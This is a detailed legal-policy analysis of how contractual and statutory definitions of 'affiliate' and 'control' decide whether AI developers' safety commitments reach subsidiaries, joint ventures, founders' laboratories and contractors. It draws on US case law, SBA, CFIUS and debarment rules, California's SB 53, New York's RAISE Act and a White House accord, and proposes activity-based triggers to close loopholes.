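Two years later, a New York trial court heard a case close to the one Smith had warned about. Joseph Korff, a lawyer, had helped the developer Richard Corbett with a large building project beside Tampa airport. In a 1990 letter, Corbett promised him 5% of the gross receipts of "International Plaza, its partners or affiliates", rising to 10% after the first $26.25 million. Corbett signed on behalf of "all entities in which he has an interest". In 1993 he created another company, CSAT, which received much of the project's revenue. But the judge, as the New York City Bar Association recounts, followed *Ellington* and held that CSAT's receipts didn't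 count, because CSAT had not been an affiliate in 1990.

The New York Appellate Division (2017) then dismissed Korff's whole contract claim because the letter didn't state what he had given in return for the promise. It did not examine the ruling on affiliates. The trial decision is therefore weak authority, but under its rule a developer could easily avoid a safety commitment by putting a new model in a company it formed the week after signing.

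Another New York case reached the opposite result. The founders of a translation company had agreed that their shareholder agreement would apply to "all business entities owned by" the company, which owned none when they signed. Ten years later it turned one of its divisions into a separate company, and a founder claimed the same rights there, including a board seat. The trial judge held that *Ellington* did not apply, since the phrase could only have referred to future companies. In *Ciment v. Spantran, Inc* (2017), the New York Appellate Division upheld a preliminary order in the founder's favour without mentioning *Ellington*. If a young AI developer with no subsidiaries promised that its "affiliates" would run safety tests, it might face the same argument that the word must mean companies formed later.

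### "Now or hereafter"

*Imation Corp. v. Koninklijke Philips* (2009) shows the effect that forward-looking words can have in a contract. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, decided it under New York contract law. In 1995 Philips and 3M licensed each other's patents on optical discs and similar storage. 3M spun off its storage business as Imation the next year, and Imation took over the agreement. Philips's licence covered Imation and its "subsidiaries", which the agreement defined as any business in which Imation "now or hereafter has more than a fifty percent (50%) ownership interest".

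The agreement expired on March 1, 2000, but the licences lasted as long as the patents. In 2003 Imation formed a joint venture with the Indian company Moser Baer and took 51% of it. In 2006 Imation bought Memorex. Philips said neither the joint venture nor Memorex had a licence, because neither had been a subsidiary before the agreement expired, and the trial court agreed.

The Federal Circuit reversed that decision. It read the licence as a single grant, made in 1995 to a class of companies whose membership could grow or shrink. The definition of subsidiary used the word "hereafter" with no end date. The definition just before it, of the licensed patents, referred to the expiration date, so the court assumed that the parties had left it out of the subsidiary definition on purpose.

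*Imation* came five years before *Ellington*, but the two are consistent because the *Imation* agreement contained the kind of explicit wording that *Ellington* later required. Courts outside New York disagree about how to treat contracts without such wording. In 2020, two federal appeals courts considered the same clause in AT&T's mobile phone contract. Under the clause, customers agreed to arbitrate disputes with AT&T's phone company and its "affiliates." AT&T's parent company bought the satellite television company DIRECTV in 2015, and two phone customers later sued DIRECTV over unwanted sales calls.

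The Fourth Circuit's *Diana Mey v. DIRECTV, LLC* (2020) held that DIRECTV could use the arbitration clause because the ordinary meaning of "affiliates" has no time limit. In a passage quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson, the court compared later affiliates to later employees, since the clause would surely cover a dispute about what an AT&T employee told a customer, even if AT&T hired that employee years after the customer signed. The Ninth Circuit's *Revitch v. DIRECTV, LLC* (2020) followed *Ellington* instead, because the court thought it absurd to make a phone customer arbitrate with any company AT&T's parent happened to buy, perhaps decades later. When the Fourth Circuit case went back to the trial court, the judge found the clause overbroad and unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce (as Global Arbitration News' *District court rules an agreement purporting to require arbitration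 of any dispute* reports).

The unfairness in the AT&T cases came from surprising a consumer. An AI developer would not be surprised in the same way, because it decides which companies to form or buy and can check its commitments first. The Fourth Circuit's comparison with employees therefore seems a better guide to what a long-term safety promise means. But a drafter has no reason to rely on a court agreeing, because a short fix to the wording would settle the question.

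| Case | Wording | Did the later company count? | Change that would probably have reversed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ellington* | "any other affiliate" | No | "any other present or future affiliate" |
| Korff's letter | "its partners or affiliates" | No | "its partners or affiliates, whenever formed" |
| *Imation* | "now or hereafter has" | Yes | "now has" |
| *Revitch* | "affiliates" | No | "any affiliates, both present and future" |

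The Ninth Circuit itself suggested the change in the last row, saying it might have decided differently with that change. The change might not have been enough in *Ellington*, because the court there also thought "actually received" meant money that reached EMI itself.

The words "present or future" also have a drawback, because they include any company that later buys the developer, along with that buyer's own laboratories. This is how Ipreo ended up in breach in *Symbiont*. A developer might therefore agree to cover every future company it controls, but only named companies that control it.

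A contract also has to specify what happens when a company leaves the group. The Federal Circuit thought that Imation's subsidiaries would have a licence only while Imation kept its stake in them. The law firm Finnegan describes another patent licence with a "now or hereafter" definition, under which a former subsidiary of Matsushita kept its rights after leaving. A laboratory that a developer trained, equipped and then sold would prefer the first reading, because its safety obligations would end with the sale. The commitment can keep those obligations in force for models the laboratory began while it was an affiliate.

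### Definitions that follow people

The words "present or future" don't help if the new company isn't an affiliate. When the developer owns none of it, most of the tests described so far are hard to apply. US government contracting and labour law have dealt with this problem for decades, because contractors and employers had an incentive to start again under a new name.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) decides which companies are small enough for federal contracts reserved for small businesses. It adds a company's revenue or employees to those of its affiliates. Without a rule about new companies, the managers of a large contractor could found a small one, feed it work and win the reserved contracts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *How does SBA determine affiliation?*, in its August 2026 text, therefore contains a "newly organized concern" rule. Two companies may be affiliates under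 it if:

1. current or former officers, directors, main shareholders, managing members or key employees of the old company organise a new one;
2. the new company is in the same or a related industry;
3. those people hold one of these positions in the new company;
4. the old company supplies the new one, or will supply it, with contracts, money, technical help, guarantees for its bonds or other facilities, whether or not it charges for them.

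A "key employee" is someone whose position gives them critical influence or substantive control over how the company operates. The head of model training would probably qualify, but most engineers would not. The new company can rebut a finding of affiliation by showing a "clear line of fracture" between the two businesses.

The rule requires both shared people and continuing help. It can apply even if no one owns shares in both companies and the old company doesn't control the new one. It sets no limit on how long ago the founders left. A private contract could add a time limit, such as two years, so that a developer didn't have to trace the careers of everyone it had ever employed.

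Under the same regulation's test for economic dependence, the SBA may presume that two companies share an interest if one earned at least 70% of its revenue from the other over three years. A new company can usually rebut this presumption. In one of the regulation's examples, a nine-month-old company has two contracts, worth $900,000 and $200,000. The larger customer accounts for 82% of the total, but the company isn't that customer's affiliate, because it has had little time to find others. A dependence test is therefore weakest in a new laboratory's first year, when work is most likely to move there, but the newly organized concern rule can apply from the first day.

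Debarment law goes further by specifically addressing companies formed after an exclusion. A federal agency can debar (exclude) a dishonest or unreliable contractor from government business, but the contractor's managers might then register a new company and apply again. One agency's definition, *Affiliate* in the Code of Federal Regulations (June 2026 text), starts with control, much like Rule 405. It then lists evidence of control: interlocking management or ownership, shared interests among family members, shared facilities and equipment, and common use of employees. The last item on the list is a business organised after someone's exclusion that has the same or similar management, ownership or principal employees.

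That item doesn't require any help from the old company. The word "or" suggests that similar principal employees could be enough, though the agency would be treating the similarity as evidence of control. This breadth makes sense after an exclusion, because the agency has already decided that it shouldn't deal with the excluded person. Employees who leave a committed developer have usually done nothing that would justify exclusion. If a safety commitment copied this provision and treated signing as the triggering event, a company run by former employees could become an affiliate just because of where they used to work.

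Under US labour law, if a unionised employer shuts down and reopens under another name, the new company can be its "alter ego" and inherit its union contract. In *Crawford Door Sales* (1976), the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees relations between unions and employers, said it generally found alter ego status where two businesses had substantially identical management, purpose, operations, equipment, customers, supervision and ownership. Federal courts disagree about whether alter ego status also requires proof that the owner meant to escape the contract.

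Construction groups have often kept both companies open, one with a union and one without. In *South Prairie Construction v. Operating Engineers* (1976), a parent company owned a unionised highway builder in Oklahoma and began using a non-union subsidiary for similar work there. The union argued that its contract should cover both, relying on a related doctrine under which two linked companies can be a single employer. The U.S. Supreme Court left in place a finding that the two companies were a single employer, but sent the case back to the labour board to decide whether their workers belonged in the same bargaining unit. The board decided they did not, so the contract did not extend to the non-union workers.

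The union had shown that the companies belonged together but still lost, because its contract covered only a particular group of workers. A safety commitment has the same weakness if it promises tests only for models trained at a named laboratory. One advantage of the alter ego doctrine over the other definitions is that it binds the new company itself, which a private contract can't do.

### A laboratory controlled by the same shareholder

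Suppose a founder holds 55% of the votes in a developer, D. After D signs its safety commitment, she starts a second laboratory, N, and holds 60% of its votes. N hires its own researchers, rents its own computers and has no contracts with D.

D owns no shares in N, so a threshold that counts only D's holdings doesn't cover N. The newly organized concern rule doesn't apply either, because D gives N no help. N isn't D's alter ego, since the two have different staff and equipment and D is still operating. But one person has the power to direct both companies, so Rule 405, the SBA's general test and the debarment definition all treat them as under common control. A commitment that covered present and future companies under common control would include N.

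That is the right answer, because otherwise the founder could choose, project by project, whether the commitment applied. Whenever a safety test looked inconvenient, she could move the model to N without needing approval from anyone outside her control.

Common control is less obvious when several people share it. Say three founders each hold 18% of D and 25% of N, and all the other shareholders are small. No founder has a majority in either company, but together they hold 54% of D and 75% of N. The SBA presumes that each of several roughly equal minority holders has control if their combined stake is large compared with any other holding. The founders could rebut this by showing that they don't have control. An AI commitment could use the same presumption, but should limit it to D's founders and managers, so that unrelated companies don't count as affiliates just because they share investors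 with D.

As with Ipreo and Markit, D could be liable for a company it can't direct, and D's other shareholders would bear part of the loss from a decision that only the founder could make. D's counterparty should therefore ask the founder to sign too, and to promise personally that any AI laboratory she controls will accept the same terms. If that promise mentions laboratories she may start later, the parties wouldn't need to argue about whether a company formed later counts as an affiliate.

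### A laboratory founded by people who left

Suppose six senior researchers resign from D and start a company, R. They raise money from new investors, rent computers elsewhere, and take no code or model weights with them. D owns no shares in R and has no contracts with it.

R doesn't meet the common control test, because nobody controls both companies, or the newly organized concern rule, because D supplies R with nothing. It isn't an alter ego, because its owners, equipment and investors are different. The debarment provision doesn't apply, because there has been no exclusion. R looks like a relocated part of D only if one considers just the people. It is in the same industry, and the six may know more about D's methods than anyone still there.

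R should normally stay outside D's commitment. D can't make a competitor run safety tests, so including R would make D responsible for the conduct of people who had left its control. D would try to protect itself, perhaps by holding back pay from employees who wanted to start companies, or by refusing to sign the commitment. Researchers might also avoid working for committed developers if that could impose obligations on any company they founded later.

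The people most likely to leave also include some who think their employer isn't careful enough. A group of former senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. If a commitment binding OpenAI had followed them, OpenAI would have been answerable for a rival it had no say in, and they would have had to show they were independent before setting their own safety policies. A broad definition would discourage this kind of departure as much as one meant to evade the commitment.

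The drawback of leaving R out is that R could build the same model D would have built, without the tests. Knowledge of how to train a model may matter more than the company that holds it, and no definition based on control will cover that knowledge once someone leaves with it. Only a law that applies to every developer, or a commitment R makes itself, would bind R directly.

The answer changes if D keeps helping R. Suppose D gives R discounted computers and a licence to its training code, and agrees to buy access to the finished model. All four parts of the newly organized concern rule are now met, so R would have to show a clear line of fracture. It could point to its independent board and investors, but a clear fracture will be hard to show if R can't train the model without D's computers. D could also now influence R's conduct by refusing the computers or the licence until R agrees to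 run the tests.

The rule has a gap when the old company gives all its help at once, because it refers to a company that "is furnishing or will furnish" assistance. If D handed over a nearly finished model on the day R opened and had no further dealings with R, R could argue that the help had ended before anyone asked whether the two were affiliates. Adding "or has furnished" would cover that transfer.

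## What do AI safety laws and commitments say about affiliates now?

California and New York both define "affiliate" in their laws on advanced AI, but neither law makes a developer answerable for what its affiliates do. Both laws add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own to determine whether the developer is large enough for the strictest duties, and they place those duties on whichever company trained the model. The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force and makes each company responsible for "its own technology".

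The state laws have one big advantage over a private promise. If six researchers leave a developer and train a large enough model at a new company, the law applies to the new company directly, without proof of a tie to the old one. The affiliate definition determines only how strict the new company's duties are.

### California's missing definition of control

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a company's affiliates as anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and anyone under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. SEC Rule 405 defines affiliates the same way but also explains what control means, which SB 53 does not. The chapter on AI developers defines twelve terms, and "control" is not one of them. Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section has the same twelve. Elsewhere in the law, the word mostly concerns control of the AI itself, as in the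 risk of a model "evading the control" of its developer.

A court would have to decide what "control" means. Rule 405 is the obvious place to look because its wording is so close, but another definition could change the result. An investor with 7% of the votes and a right to terminate significant contracts has control under the CFIUS regulations and probably doesn't under Rule 405.

Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a broad reading. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", which might favour a narrow reading, but it is hard to describe a company that way if it has trained a model large enough for the law to apply. The broad reading therefore seems stronger.

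SB 53 doesn't give any agency the power to settle the point by regulation. An earlier version would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. "Affiliate" isn't among them, although a change to the definition of "large frontier developer" could alter how affiliates count.

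When the department makes its recommendations, it has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test that relies on "control" without defining it does badly on all three.

### What the $500 million line changes

Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if, "together with its affiliates", it had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The law uses the term "affiliates" only for this revenue test.

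| California duty or penalty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for new models | No | Yes |
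| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
| Face SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Suppose a new laboratory, N, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and has no revenue. A cloud company with $50 billion in yearly revenue holds 30% of N's votes and supplies N's computers. N is a frontier developer regardless of its relationship with the cloud company, because it trained the model.

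If the cloud company controls N, the two are affiliates and their combined revenue is $50 billion. That makes N a large frontier developer, which must write and follow a safety framework. If the cloud company doesn't control N, the combined revenue is zero, and N could release the same model without publishing any plan for assessing whether it might help someone build a biological weapon. A 30% voting stake would count as control under the Fed's tiers, but lawyers could argue for years about whether it does under Rule 405.

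The cloud company has no duties in either case unless it also trained a model or "initiated the training" of this one. If it pressed N to skip a safety assessment that N's framework required, N would face the penalty.

N isn't a small company in the ordinary sense. Suppose, roughly, that an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. N's model would then need about 139 million chip-hours, which would cost about $280 million. The legislature described the large category as meant for "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is a poor measure of the resources of a start-up that spends its investors' money. Adding affiliates' revenue only partly corrects this. If five wealthy investors each put in $60 million and none of them had control, N's revenue under the law would still be zero.

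Affiliate status became more important in September 2025, when lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee attributes this and several other changes to opposition concerns. A laboratory with $300 million in revenue would have exceeded the old threshold by itself, but it exceeds the new one only if its affiliates bring in more than $200 million.

The definition can also count companies that have nothing to do with AI as affiliates. If one investment firm controls both N and a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales, N is a large frontier developer. This does much less harm than it would in a private commitment, because the supermarket's sales are only used to help measure N's financial backing, and nobody becomes responsible for what the supermarket does.

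If an investor takes control of N in June 2027, SB 53 doesn't specify whether N must count the investor's revenue from 2026, when the two were not yet affiliates. The same problem arose in *Ellington*.

### When several companies share the work

SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but has no similar provision for their computing. Suppose company A trains a model with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and gives it to its sister company B, which trains it further with another 0.6 × 10²⁶. The finished model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the law's threshold of 10²⁶. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used more than 10²⁶.

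A court might not accept that argument. SB 53 measures a model by the original training run plus any later training that a developer applies to it, so B could be responsible for the total. That reading fits the law's purpose better, and a company that relied on the other would be taking a real risk. Still, the legislature could have avoided the argument by adding "together with its affiliates" here too.

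SB 53 may also leave a gap when a developer moves a finished model to an affiliate. Say a committed developer, D, trains a model and transfers the weights to an affiliate, E, which sells access to it. E hasn't trained anything, so it isn't a frontier developer. D must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" the model, meaning makes it available to a third party, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether an affiliate is a third party. If it is, D must publish the report before E gets the weights. If it isn't, D could argue that it never deployed the model, and then perhaps nobody has to publish a report.

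Giving another company a model mainly so that the company can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. That exception makes sense for outside safety testers, who need access before release, but it would also cover many research partnerships. D's safety framework must describe how D protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but a transfer to a partner is authorised if D's management approved it.

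The whistleblower rules have a similar limit. They bar a frontier developer from silencing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If a corporate group employed its safety staff through a separate services company that trains no models, the rules wouldn't directly apply to that company's confidentiality agreements, although California's general whistleblower law would.

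SB 53 may do better than Rule 405 when D pays an independent laboratory, L, to train a single model. L trained the model, so L is a frontier developer if the run was large enough. D might be one too, because it arguably "initiated the training". But that phrase may be meant only to cover unfinished training runs.

The European Union's AI Act handles this case more clearly. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", which includes a company that has a model developed and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. D would be the provider if it released L's model as its own, even if it owned no shares in L and had no power over L's management. If L released the model under L's name, L would be the provider. The definition depends on what each company did with the model, so a 49% stake or a carefully limited veto right doesn't change the answer.

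### New York's ownership filings

New York passed its law in 2025 and replaced the text before it took effect. The replacement, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies from January 1, 2027, to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It has the same definition of "affiliate" and the same $500 million threshold as California's law, and it also fails to define "control".

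New York does define "person", and the definition includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". Companies A and B might therefore count together as one person who trained the model. The definition could also cover two owners who jointly run a laboratory that neither controls alone, though each would presumably deny acting in concert with the other.

The law also creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it adopt rules to implement the law. Those rules could probably explain what control means, so New York, unlike California, has a way to fix the gap.

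The biggest difference is that a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list:

- everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer;
- everyone who did so in the past five years, including past owners of its predecessors.

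The second item is useful when a laboratory has changed hands or restarted under a new name, because the old owners stay on the list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its information changes materially or ownership of the model is transferred. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file.

A publicly traded developer has to list only owners of 50% or more. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, it would not have to list Google, which owned about 14% in June 2026. The 50% threshold may be deliberate, because federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report their holdings. But that rule doesn't cover non-voting shares, and Google's shares in Anthropic were non-voting when the CMA examined them.

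The filing also covers a developer's owners but not the companies it owns. If D holds 20% of a partner, D doesn't have to disclose the stake in its own statement. The stake would appear only if the partner filed a statement too.

The filing requirement is also circular. Only large frontier developers have to file, and Laboratory N, which has no revenue, is large only if its backer controls it. If N decides that the backer doesn't control it, N files nothing, and the office never receives the list of owners that might have led it to disagree. The requirement therefore helps the regulator least with the companies whose status depends most on who owns them. Requiring a statement from every frontier developer would fix this and would add little work, since few companies train models this large.

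New York's penalties for repeat offenders are higher than California's, at up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Its deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is also shorter, at 72 hours.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published an agreement on AI safety with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently, and give oversight to an independent committee of its board. The six companies were already following several of these practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

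Press reports differ on which companies the signatures represent. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists Sundar Pichai as signing for Google and Elon Musk for xAI, while Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists Alphabet and SpaceXAI. In a contract, that difference could decide a lawsuit. Alliance Data lost its case against Blackstone because only Blackstone's shell company had signed. Similarly, a promise by Google alone wouldn't bind the other companies that its parent, Alphabet, owns.

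How the accord treats affiliates matters less because nobody can sue to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The accord's central sentence is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A model that D trains is plainly D's own technology, and a model that L trains for D under a contract that gives D the weights probably is too. A model that belongs to a 50/50 joint venture is harder to assign, because each owner could describe it as the venture's technology, and the venture hasn't signed anything.

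Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is among the six, although both have invested heavily in companies that are. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2023 that the company could carry on OpenAI's work itself. If it did, the accord would not cover that work. SB 53 would apply to Microsoft as soon as it began training a large enough model, and its revenue would give it all the duties of a large frontier developer.

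The companies' representatives will meet regularly to establish safety "standards and best practices", Deutscher reports. Those standards could specify whether a company's controls must cover models trained by its subsidiaries and joint ventures, and could require that the auditor have access to those businesses. A parent can order a subsidiary to open its records, but a minority-owned partner could refuse unless its agreement with the developer provides for an audit.

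| Text | Who has the duties | When it covers a model that a partner trained | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The person who trained the model or began to | The partner has the duties itself, and its affiliates' revenue affects how strict they are | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, but a "person" can be a group acting in concert | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation, for large developers |
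| EU AI Act | The provider of the model | The developer has the duties if it had the model developed and markets it as its own | Fines |
| White House accord | The six companies | Only if the model is the company's "own technology" | None announced |

### Making a company's own framework enforceable

SB 53 gives some voluntary promises legal force. A large frontier developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, and it can face a civil penalty if it doesn't. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches "industry-consensus best practices", which could come to include the accord's voluntary outside audits. If a developer wrote those audits into its framework and then skipped one, California's Attorney General could sue it. New York has an equivalent rule.

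The wording of a framework's scope therefore matters more than it did when frameworks were purely voluntary. By law, the framework must apply to the developer's own frontier models. The developer could also promise to apply the same tests to any model trained by its joint ventures, or not to license its weights to a partner that hasn't accepted the framework. If the developer broke such a promise, the Attorney General could argue that it had failed to comply with its framework, even if the partner was not an affiliate under any test.

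A promise of this kind is still weaker than a contract, because the developer can withdraw it on its own. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without the state's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a developer could promise in January to cover its partners, drop the promise in June, and transfer the work in July.

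## Which definition would keep moved AI work inside the commitment?

An affiliate definition can't cover every company that AI work might move to, because the developer may have no stake in or control over some of them. A 50% ownership threshold covers most moves between companies with the same owners, provided it counts the founders' shares and includes companies formed later. To cover other moves, the developer has to promise not to hand weights, staff or computers to a company that hasn't accepted the same safety terms.

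### Six places the work could go

In each of these invented cases, D is the developer that made the commitment, and the other company does work that the commitment would cover if D did it.

| Company | Votes | Board | Contracts | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% partner | D 19.9%, a founder 51% | D names one of seven directors | D licenses its model weights to the partner and provides 60% of its revenue | 90 of its own, 10 lent by D |
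| 49% non-voting stake | D none, though it owns 49% of the shares | D sends an observer | D provides 1% of revenue | All its own |
| Joint venture | D 50%, a cloud company 50% | Three directors each | Both owners must approve the budget and chief executive | Half lent by D |
| New subsidiary | D 100%, formed after signing | D names everyone | Takes over D's next model | All moved from D |
| Founder's laboratory | D none; D's founder has 80%, and 55% of D | The founder names a majority | None with D | All its own |
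| Contractor | D none | D names nobody | Trains D's next model on computers D supplies, for 20% of its revenue | All its own |

The next table shows whether each test makes the company D's affiliate.

| Company | 50% threshold | 25% threshold | Rule 405 | Bank-style tiers | CFIUS-style test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% partner | No | No | Unclear | Presumed yes | Unclear |
| 49% non-voting stake | No | Only if non-voting shares count | No | Presumed yes | No |
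| Joint venture | Only if it says "at least" | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| New subsidiary | Yes, if later companies count | Yes, if later companies count | Yes, if later companies count | Yes, if later companies count | Yes, if later companies count |
| Founder's laboratory | Only if the founder's shares count | Only if the founder's shares count | Yes | Only if the founder's shares count | Only if the founder's rights count |
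| Contractor | No | No | No | No | No |

The 19.9% partner is the hardest to classify. Its founder can outvote D, but Rule 405 allows several people to control a company at once, and D might be one of them because the partner might not survive without D's revenue and weights. Under the CFIUS test, D's right to end its own contract with the partner is weaker than the right of the 7% investor in the regulation, who could end the company's contracts with others. But the licence might give D control if it requires D to approve every product built on the weights, because D would then be choosing the partner's business lines, which is on the CFIUS list. Under the bank tiers, D is presumed to control the partner because it has more than 15% of the votes and far more than 2% of the revenue, though D could try to rebut that by pointing to the founder's majority.

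For the non-voting stake, the bank tiers presume control because D has over a third of the total equity. D would have a good chance of rebutting the presumption, since it has no votes and hardly any business with the company.

Control of the joint venture can depend on the right to appoint one officer. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, two companies each own half of a joint venture and can veto its important decisions, and CFIUS treats both as having control. Rule 405 is less clear because neither owner can direct the venture alone. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that wrote the Affiliates Rule, also tests for control in fact in its antiboycott rules. It presumes that a US company controls an equal joint venture abroad if the company can appoint the chief operating officer. If the company has neither that right nor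 any other sign of control, BIS makes no presumption. Under a similar test, D could avoid the presumption by giving up the right to appoint that officer, even if all its researchers stayed where they were.

Whether the new subsidiary counts may depend on which state's law governs the contract. New York's default rule in *Ellington* excludes companies formed after signing. In *Symbiont*, the Delaware court judged affiliate status at the time of the alleged breach. According to Skadden, the court called it absurd to judge status at signing, because either partner could then have formed a company right afterward and competed through it. Kirkland's *Back to the Future* (2021) notes that the Delaware court rejected New York's reliance on the present tense, but that courts in both states will follow explicit wording.

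Only Rule 405 covers the founder's laboratory without extra wording, because its definition of "affiliate" includes companies under common control. The other tests specify when a holder controls a company, so a contract that uses one of them also has to specify whose holdings and rights count. The bank rule's method of adding a controlling shareholder's shares doesn't help here, because D has no votes of its own in the laboratory.

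### Why the contractor escapes

Even a 1% ownership threshold would not cover the contractor, because D owns none of it. D also has no say over the contractor's budget, managers or other customers, so it doesn't control the contractor under Rule 405 or the CFIUS test. The bank rule's presumption of control for management contracts doesn't apply either, because D doesn't run the contractor. The Code of Federal Regulations also generally bars finding that a company had control while it held less than 5% of the votes, unless the Fed had already found control or has issued a preliminary determination.

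All five tests depend on who directs a company, whereas the safety commitment is about who does the work. The two usually match because developers do most of their research inside companies they direct, but they differ when a developer buys the research from someone else.

The fix suggested for Rule 405, redefining control as power over the training of this one model, would cover the contractor, but it would in effect be an activity test. Calling the contractor an affiliate would also be awkward, since D might then be answerable for the 80% of the contractor's business that has nothing to do with D.

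### Regulating the company that spends the money

A statute can put duties directly on the contractor. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers based on their spending, instead of regulating models based on their technical properties. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law could then cover everything risky the company does, including how it guards unpublished algorithms and vets new employees.

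One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has remedies, such as the common control tests in banking and the labour-law test for treating linked companies as one enterprise. They add that an attempt to evade the law would probably be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

A common control test works well when one owner splits one business. If D spends $1.2 billion through two subsidiaries at $600 million each, the test combines their spending. But suppose $300 million of D's $1.2 billion goes to the contractor that trained the model. The law covers D but not the contractor, because the contractor spent only $300 million. The listed remedies mostly deal with companies that share owners or managers, and D and the contractor share neither.

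Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which training one model with 10²⁶ operations would trigger rules for the whole company. That would cover a contractor whose model was large enough, much as SB 53 does. They concede that dangerous capabilities may eventually spread to developers well below any spending threshold, and that they have no very good answer for regulating those developers.

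### Following the work

An activity test covers a company because of the work it does or the assets it receives, whoever owns it. Debarment law already works partly this way, and CFIUS sometimes bases its decision on the assets too. In one CFIUS example, a foreign company buys nearly everything an equipment maker owned, a week after the maker stopped production. The buyer has acquired a US business because the purchase included the employees, know-how and customer relationships, whereas buying only an empty warehouse would not count.

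For a safety commitment, the test could apply to any company that does one of the following as part of work on a covered model:

- receives model weights, training code or unpublished training methods from D;
- uses research staff whom D lends or pays;
- uses more than a stated amount of training compute that D supplies or pays for;
- trains a model for D to own or release.

The parties need to define "covered model" first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. That definition moves with the state of the art without renegotiation, although someone has to choose the benchmarks.

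Receipt of weights is the easiest trigger to check, since D can log every copy that leaves its systems. But a partner can learn a lot from D's training methods or from training on the outputs of D's models, so the list should include those too.

When staff move, their roles matter more than their number. Two senior researchers can take more of the work with them than fifty technicians can. The debarment rules in the eCFR usefully count as a "principal" anyone in a technical position "capable of substantially influencing the development or outcome" of the work. Limiting the trigger to people whom D lends or pays leaves out researchers who resign and start their own company.

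The compute trigger needs more care. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold. They also note that anyone measuring training compute must decide, for example, whether to count failed runs or the computing that produced artificial training data. A contract can avoid some of these questions by counting the compute D supplies for research, which D can look up in its own records. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations a year, a tenth of California's figure, comes to about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million, on the same assumptions as the cost estimate for SB 53. A strong model can still come from a smaller run, so this trigger works only alongside the others.

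The activity test covers the 19.9% partner, the joint venture, the new subsidiary and the contractor. It doesn't cover the 49% company, which seems right because D has moved nothing there. It also misses the founder's laboratory, because D sends it nothing, so the commitment still needs an affiliate definition.

### What the developer can promise by itself

An activity test can identify the contractor but can't bind it, because the contractor hasn't signed anything. If D promised that the contractor would run safety tests and it didn't, D would owe damages, but the contractor could carry on as before. Ipreo was in the same position in *Symbiont*. It owed damages for Markit's conduct, but Kirkland notes that Markit was not directly exposed to an injunction, a court order to stop.

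D can instead promise not to give the contractor weights, staff, computers or an order for a model until the contractor signs the safety terms. D can always keep this promise, because it only has to refrain from acting. If D is about to break it, the other party can ask a court to stop D before it hands over the weights. Once the contractor has signed, it is directly obliged to run the tests.

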